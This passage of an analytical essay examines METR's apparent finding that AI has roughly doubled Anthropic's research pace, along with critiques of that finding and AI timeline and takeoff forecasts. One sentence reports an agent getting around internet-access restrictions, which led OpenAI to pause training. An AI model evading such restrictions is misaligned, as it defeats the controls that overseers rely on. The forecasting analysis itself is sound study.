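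Depending on this assumption, the same benchmark scores can imply either no acceleration or a large one. Suppose three models, six months apart, score 50%, 70% and 90%. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the two gains in ability are equal and progress is steady. If most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard, the second gain is larger. With a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped choice, it is about 1.6 times the first. The assumption matters most when scores are near the top of a benchmark, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

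METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models. Rodriguez says almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate. That is compatible with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate if most results are near two and only a few assumptions produce the extremes. But a doubling is less certain than the published interval suggests.

### A single jump or a lasting change

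The apparent speed-up depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year, based on a line the company fitted through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a lead of about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only one point above it.

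One model can make a new trend look much steeper. A line from the old trend's level in October 2025 to Mythos Preview six months later rises at about 25 points a year, or 1.85 times the old rate of 13.6. If progress returns to the old rate, the apparent speed-up shrinks with every later model.

Toby Ord's objection is based on this possibility. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before after accounting for the jump. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would gain about 26 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8-point jump leaves about 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate.

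Ord may be allowing too much for the jump from the latest larger training run. If earlier generations also included larger runs that produced jumps, the old trend already contains them, and removing only the latest one makes the comparison unfair. His point is still consistent with METR's finding that training compute has not grown faster than before, because compute can grow at a steady average rate while the size of the largest runs rises in steps, with a burst of progress after each.

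The best evidence for a lasting change comes from three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after the jump, it would have gained about 19 points over the year. METR's estimate of 1.9x, which includes the three models, implies a gain of about 26 points.

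Model 2 probably contributes little to that difference. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. That is a little over a month of progress at the old rate, so most of the support for a faster trend after Mythos Preview presumably comes from Models 3 and 4. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic built it for internal work and may not have given it a broad range of skills.

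Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, contain lower estimates. The Opus 5.5 card from September gives a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the Haiku 5.5 card gives about 1.7x. METR's figure of 1.9x is higher than the Haiku card's because it adds data from newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The rise from 1.5x to 1.9x does not show that the pace kept increasing over the autumn, since 1.5x is a minimum and 1.9x includes more models. The three figures also do not independently confirm one another, because they all draw on Anthropic's test results.

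Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the AECI is only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Without that evidence, a speed-up of 1.4x to 1.9x seems a fair reading of the scores.

### Crediting AI by elimination

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1x increase and other causes account for 0.2. Without AI's contribution, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Kwa's estimate of 1.8x, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, is close to this. This is mildly reassuring, although Kwa also works at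 METR and his method depends on several guesses.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same year without AI. The published argument therefore rests largely on considering everything else that could have raised the pace, judging how much each factor could have contributed, and attributing most of the remaining speed-up to AI.

METR is confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's reasoning that a marked acceleration in progress would be surprising, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. If compute has not grown faster, some other input must have grown remarkably, and work done by AI is an obvious candidate.

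Hiring is another possible factor, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest. But to double the pace through hiring alone, Anthropic would need 3.5 times as many researchers as its usual growth would have provided, according to Kwa's formula, which uses an exponent of 0.55 for research labour. With an exponent of a third, it would need eight times as many. For a pace 1.2 times as fast, the same two exponents give only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many. Hiring could therefore plausibly explain the part of the speed-up that METR does not attribute to AI, but is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up.

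A research breakthrough or a large new source of data could also have started the acceleration. METR thinks that such causes played a large role in late 2025 but that they cannot explain why the faster pace has lasted. This is a reasonable argument against a single discovery as the explanation, but a weaker one against a series of discoveries or a better way of organising research that keeps producing gains.

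Some direct evidence also points to AI's role. One researcher cited by Brinsa said staff had left some experiments untried when a single idea took one or two days to code. Another described finding promising directions because staff can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If implementing an idea takes two days and running it takes one, an agent that implements it in an hour or two lets a researcher test more than twice as many ideas in the same time. This speeds up progress only if the company has enough chips for the extra experiments and some of the extra ideas are good.

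The acceleration begins around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. This match in dates is weaker evidence of AI's contribution than it seems, because METR attributes much of the early acceleration to other causes. By Kwa's method, the 2.5-fold rise in code output by the end of 2025 would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times after the eightfold rise. If AI's contribution grew that much while the total pace stayed constant, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. Alternatively, the pace may still be rising, which a single straight line since October 2025 would hide. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

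### Where the elimination is weak

AI's 80% share depends on the size of the speed-up as well as on its other causes, because AI is credited with most of what those causes don't explain. Suppose other causes add 0.2 times the old pace. If the new pace is twice the old one, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, or 80%. If the new pace is 1.4 times the old one, as in Ord's reading, AI supplies only 0.2 of the extra 0.4, or 50%.

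The effects of these causes also multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that hiring alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast, AI alone 1.5 times as fast, and both together 1.95 times as fast. AI gets 53% of the credit for the increase if we count its effect first and 68% if we count it after hiring. AI's share therefore depends partly on the accounting method, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on what it was.

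METR's confident statement covers training compute, but most research compute at a frontier company may go to experiments. If Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments grew unusually fast, or if it moved chips from safety work to capabilities work, research could have sped up without larger training runs. The check that Anthropic dropped might have helped test the second possibility. METR saw internal data relevant to compute for experiments and may have good reasons for discounting this explanation, but readers cannot evaluate those reasons.

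### Twelve times as productive

Informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji reactions, gave a much larger number. In October, employees said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's pace. Even if the 12x were accurate, the pace would be only about 3.9 times as fast under Kwa's exponent of 0.55, and 2.3 times as fast under an exponent of a third. To explain the 1.7x that METR's estimates imply for AI, researchers would need to be only about 2.5 to 4.7 times as productive. The respondents could be exaggerating by a factor of two and a half or more without contradicting METR's conclusion,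 so the polls do little to confirm it.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt even those answers. People who use agents all day may be right that they finish far more, but much of the extra work may be less valuable than what they did before.

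### The comparison period and the choice of tasks

METR notes that it could have overestimated the speed-up if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The speed-up is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth, so a slow earlier period raises it just as fast recent growth does. If Anthropic's normal growth rate was a quarter higher than the rate measured for those years, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

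This concern gets some support from METR's finding that the acceleration was only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. Ord also arrives at 1.4x, but by a different calculation. According to Rodriguez, METR says the difference could be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were. Bot Mutiny describes the first explanation as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low. If Anthropic was catching up, the frontier as a whole has sped up less than the company has, but if rivals tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide to real progress.

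The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced.

The AECI also concentrates on tasks with easily verified results, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR says the index could also miss progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though models have recently begun to solve famous open problems. A nearly saturated benchmark cannot measure that kind of gain.

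### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence that any such limit would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

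METR concludes that without visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. Its result does not show that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, because a company can have enough chips and data to keep improving its models while each improvement still gets harder to find. Staff told METR that, for now, AI mainly assists people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs of this.

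### Anthropic's response and its own threshold

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including an assessment of where the company stands against its safety policy.

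The policy's threshold is two years' progress in one year. By the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

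Besides criticising the rounding, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

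Benchmark scores cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The definition of the threshold is also open to argument. Cotra describes it as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's 1.9x is relative to Anthropic's typical rate before October 2025. If the company's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that typical rate, 1.9x becomes about 1.6x. However, the threshold also covers a doubling that is about to happen, so Anthropic can meet it based on models it has not finished.

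Anthropic seems to have used that second route when it told investors it might soon meet the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the latest filing says Anthropic has crossed it, based on both the current pace and what the company expects from its next models. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has not said how it will respond, only that it is evaluating the implications.

### Why public time horizons show less

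If Anthropic has really doubled its pace, we might expect time horizons to grow faster. In the public data, a gain of about 15 index points a year coincided with time horizons doubling about every four months, or about five points per doubling. The table applies that conversion to the different estimates of the speed-up.

| Speed-up over the earlier pace | Index points per year | Implied doubling time |
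|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4.0 months |
| 1.1x: METR's lowest alternative | 16.5 | 3.6 months |
| 1.4x: all developers' models | 21 | 2.9 months |
| 1.7x: Haiku 5.5 system card | 25.5 | 2.4 months |
| 1.9x: METR's main AECI estimate | 28.5 | 2.1 months |

METR reports a doubling time for horizons of roughly 3.6 months, which matches the lowest row with any speed-up. Over a year, horizons would grow about 50-fold with a doubling time of 2.1 months and about 10-fold with one of 3.6 months.

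Unreleased models seem to account for little of the gap, although they are the most obvious explanation because METR publishes horizons only for public models. The Haiku card's estimate excludes the newest internal models and still implies a doubling time of 2.4 months.

Averaging over a longer period explains more. If horizons doubled every four months from January 2024 to October 2025 and every 2.1 months after that, they would have doubled about 11 times by November 2026, or once every three months on average. A single trend line through the whole period would hide much of a recent speed-up, but it would still show a somewhat shorter doubling time than METR found.

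The difference between one company and the whole frontier probably matters at least as much. If Anthropic starts a year 8 index points behind a rival and gains 28 while the rival gains 15, it finishes 5 points ahead, but the best score from any company rises by only 20. By the same conversion, that gives a doubling time of three months instead of 2.1. Epoch's public record, which covers all developers, rose steadily by about 15 points a year up to June 2026, so it shows no clear acceleration, and neither do the public horizon measurements.

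The relationship between the two scales may also have changed. Naam's rate of five points per doubling comes from public models and may not hold for Anthropic's index or for much stronger models. Mythos Preview was an early test of the rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings since Claude Opus 4.6, which would have taken the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. Naam's rate gives a smaller increase. If Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's old trend line, Mythos Preview was about eight points ahead of Opus 4.6, which is 1.6 doublings and gives a horizon of about 37 hours.

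Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours. The usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons suggests a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours, at most double Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Either METR's tasks were too short to show how much better Mythos Preview was, or part of its gain on the index did not carry over to long tasks.

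## What further shortening would say about takeoff speed

If horizons double every two months instead of every four, AI reaches any given task length in half the time. The implications are less clear for takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves once it can do research about as well as people. Forecasters usually choose a milestone, such as AI that can do all of a company's coding, and extend a trend to estimate when AI will reach it. They then model how much faster research would go from there. A shorter doubling time mainly makes the milestone date earlier. It is evidence about what happens afterwards only if AI's own research work caused the shortening.

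### From a doubling time to a date

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, to 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. The table shows how long that would take, counting from the model's announcement in April 2026. The last column starts instead from 35 hours in November, the middle of Todd's indirect estimate for the strongest available models.

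| Doubling time | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, from 16 hours in April 2026 | Date, from 35 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 | May 2030 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 28 | August 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2 months | 14 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months, then 10% less each time | 21 | January 2028 | May 2028 |

In the last row, the first doubling takes four months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24. The first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the first seven take about 21 months. The total never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 40 months after the start.

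Small changes to the 10% reduction have little effect on how long the first seven doublings take but a large effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 24 months and becomes infinite after 80. If each takes 15% less, it reaches a working year after 18 months and becomes infinite after 27. A year of data would not be enough to distinguish these cases, because after 12 months the 10% reduction makes the horizon only 1.3 times as long as a constant four-month doubling time would, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.

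Shrinking doubling times need not lead to infinity at all, as Ord shows with loops that always take the same time.

These are reasons not to extend the trend lines very far. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, apparently by a member of METR's staff, stops at one working month (167 hours), which it likens to a new hire's first project. It projects that horizons will reach that length at the end of 2027 if they double every four months, or at the end of 2029 if they double every seven. After that, AI might speed up research, or limits on the growth of training compute might slow it around 2030. Horizons would reach a working year before any such limit in 2030 if they double every four months, but not if they double every seven.

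The starting value also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's test. A 16-hour horizon on METR's test would then correspond to 320 hours on such tasks, and would reach a working year in less than 11 months if it doubled every four months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI at 16 minutes, nearly 13 doublings short of a working year. These differences change the date of reaching a working year by years, much more than the choice between a constant four-month doubling time and a slowly shrinking one.

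### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. One method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend to the horizon of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

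The project's later model forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling either has the same effect. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount, allowing for growth in chips, staff and AI's contribution to research.

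Originally, the modeller made the first estimate by guessing what horizon an Automated Coder would have and how horizons grow with effective compute. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead describe two large weaknesses of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow superexponentially as effective compute increases.

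The case for superexponential growth is that an agent able to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should manage several months with little further improvement. A reader of Todd's article objected that a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks without much supervision may still be worse than a senior developer at guiding a huge project over several years. If long projects require new skills, such as deciding what to build, later doublings could be harder than earlier ones.

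The model's forecasts depend heavily on this dispute. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that makes growth superexponential could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's data cannot yet establish the shape of the curve, so a forecast based on horizons largely reflects what the forecaster already believed about that shape.

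In August 2026, the project therefore added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Uplift is 1 with no help from AI, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

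The result is sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound is 1.04, based on METR's follow-up trial with developers. At that value, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take 44 months, until April 2030.

The doubling time is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview's position above Anthropic's usual trend lengthens this to about three and a half months. Employees probably exaggerate, which would leave the doubling time unchanged only if the exaggeration multiplied uplift minus 1 by the same factor in every survey. Kokotajlo chose five months partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

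In the full model, growth in uplift eventually becomes superexponential too, because the last few coding tasks that AI cannot do limit engineers' overall speed. Suppose coding consists of many equal tasks and AI does 90% of them almost instantly. Engineers are then at most ten times as fast, rising to 20 times once AI does 95%. The forecast depends much less on this effect than the horizon method depends on its superexponential parameter, because growth in uplift accelerates mainly near the end.

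The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The modeller guesses what a company with an Automated Coder would earn. If that were ten times today's revenue, the milestone would be 15 points away, or about a year at the recent pace. The project expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, which would put the milestone 14 to 17 months away.

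Past revenue growth could mislead, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth can speed up even if neither company's does. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth sped up from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. This effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total, though Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year by itself.

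Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because he chose the parameters for each method. According to the update, its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

### How the forecasts moved

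AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later, then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mostly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The update lists the switch to TH1.1 among the reasons, so part of the change came from a revised test rather than from better AI.

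The August forecasts were only slightly shorter. The project compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and, by Kokotajlo's calculation, in early 2028 at 60%.

METR's report on Anthropic then had a much larger effect. On 10 November, five days after METR published it, the AI Futures Project posted an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes its main forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development much:

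| Milestone | November forecast |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research | likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR reported only about a 4% chance. The project estimated that AI was now speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

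In August, the project had judged uplift to be well behind the scenario. AI cannot have improved enough in three months to explain this reversal. Most of it must come from the forecasters replacing their own estimates of AI's contribution with METR's, which are about the pace of a whole company. Such an uncertain and heavily redacted report is weak support for a three-year change in a forecast, although the project says it also used other evidence.

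thezvi agrees that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks most of the information was already public and should have changed forecasts months earlier.

Takeoff speed is separate from the year in which AI takes over research. The August version of the model gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because it began to account for the time needed to retrain an AI before a new algorithm improves its abilities. In his personal forecast, Halstead also set a minimum of six months from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, in case the model had missed other steps that cannot run in parallel. He shortened some of the longest takeoffs as well, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production.

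### Slower forecasts

METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Its author argues that a complex model can capture more of the process but is easier to overfit and more sensitive to its assumptions. Neither model has a long record of predictions to judge it by.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median forecast was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and software could be fully automated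 years before that. The respondents answered before METR reported from inside Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Toby Ord expects the trend to slow appreciably from 2027, which fits his finding that gains from reinforcement learning are expensive to sustain. His forecast covers the period before takeoff, and it would be wrong if AI helped researchers find cheaper methods fast enough to compensate. Naam found slow growth on OpenAI's real research tasks, which also supports a later takeoff, because takeoff requires AI to speed up the work inside AI companies.

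Todd's forecast, written before METR's investigation, lies between these views and the AI Futures Project's. He thought that if existing trends continued, they would lead to something like general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that a real acceleration would shorten this to one to two years.

### What each explanation predicts next

If the choice of tasks produced the 2024 speed-up, it should disappear on tasks of a different kind. On those tasks, two frontier models released a year apart should have horizons that differ by a factor of about 3.3, as the seven-month trend implies, instead of eight. TH2 and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests have both given doubling times of under five months, but like the old tasks, they consist largely of work with checkable results, so a bias towards such work would affect them too.

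Reasoning-model training should have less effect as companies become unable to keep expanding reinforcement learning faster than their total compute. Doubling times would then lengthen, first at the companies that already use the largest share of their training compute for reinforcement learning. Until then, progress should be fastest on verifiable tasks, regardless of how much a company's own researchers use AI.

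Base models, which have had only pre-training, provide a further check. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how well they predict text. If reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, base models should have kept improving at roughly their old rate. If they have also sped up, without faster growth in pre-training compute, better research is a more likely cause, though it could be research by people rather than AI.

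A feedback loop should keep shortening doubling times even after allowing for growth in compute and staff. Suppose a company doubles its chips and researchers every year, and its models gain 15 index points in the first year, 20 in the second and 27 in the third. A loop that strengthens as models improve would produce this pattern, because AI's contribution to research would keep growing. If the gains were 15, 20 and 20, AI might have given research a single lasting boost, but so might a new training method.

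The effect should also be largest where researchers use AI most heavily and have access to the strongest models. A widening gap between such companies and others with similar resources would be evidence for a loop, but not conclusive evidence, because the leading companies could simply have better researchers, who build better models and then use them more. Ideas spreading between companies would narrow the gap even if the loop were strong.

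A growing contribution from AI could still go unseen if the gain from reinforcement learning fades at the same time.

Training pauses also make release data harder to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026, and paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

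Suppose horizons really double every three months, and the next record-setting model should arrive after six months with a horizon four times as long. If a pause delays it by two months, the measured doubling time is four months, which hides the acceleration. If the model after that arrives on its original schedule with another fourfold gain, the two releases are only four months apart, and the doubling time appears to be two months, shorter than the true three. Other companies' models would still count toward the frontier, so the distortion is largest when the delayed company was about to set the record. Withholding a finished model distorts only the public data, while pausing training also slows the company's internal progress.

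Pauses also make the AI Futures Project's forecasts harder to test. Since August, the project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible, so if a milestone comes late, the forecast may have been wrong, or companies may only have slowed down.

### Why a confirmed loop leaves takeoff speed open

Takeoff speed depends on how strong the feedback loop is and how long it lasts. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress keeps accelerating on its own when the total elasticity E is above one. Suppose a company stops adding researchers and chips, and the next doubling of its algorithms' efficiency takes eight months, close to the recent rate. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if E stayed constant.

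| Total elasticity E | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | takes 15% longer | 13 years |
| 1 | takes equally long | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | takes 13% less time | 3.9 years |
| 2 | takes half the time | 1.3 years |

AI could be making a real contribution to research in every row. If E would have been 0.5 without AI, the first row includes a substantial feedback loop, but its takeoff is ten times as slow as the last row's. The published estimates of E are too rough to distinguish between the first three rows.

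E is also unlikely to stay constant. Ord notes that apparently explosive growth may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off as it approaches some limit. If E were 1.2 for three doublings and then fell to 0.8, the acceleration would end within two years and growth would slow after that. A benchmark trend measured during the first three doublings would not show that a slowdown was coming.

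The time needed to train a new model limits the most extreme cases. With E at 2, the fifth doubling would take two weeks and the tenth about half a day. No company could retrain a frontier model that often. If each doubling required a new model and training one took three months, no doubling could take less than three months, and ten would take three years instead of 16 months. A company might combine several improvements in each new model and so take less than three years, but until that model was trained, the AI models doing the research would lack those improvements.

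A feedback loop could also speed up only part of AI research. Ord says recent economic models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run, which gives a company more AI workers of the same ability. He calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it sets a rough lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But if agents remain poor at choosing research questions, running many more of them may mainly produce better code and more tuning of known ideas. Horizons on tasks with checkable answers could then reach a working year while people still set the pace of the rest of the research. Halstead cites some evidence that this gap may not last. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste (judging which ideas are worth trying), though only on verifiable tasks.

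A shortage of chips may limit AI progress even if AI's judgement improves. Todd estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs about $2 an hour to rent and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each did work worth $50 an hour, about the typical wage of an American office worker, companies could afford to pay up to $500 an hour for the chip. When he wrote, rental prices had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Higher prices would encourage investors to pay for more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build. Meanwhile, an AI company would have to choose between running experiments, training its next model and selling the same computing power to customers.
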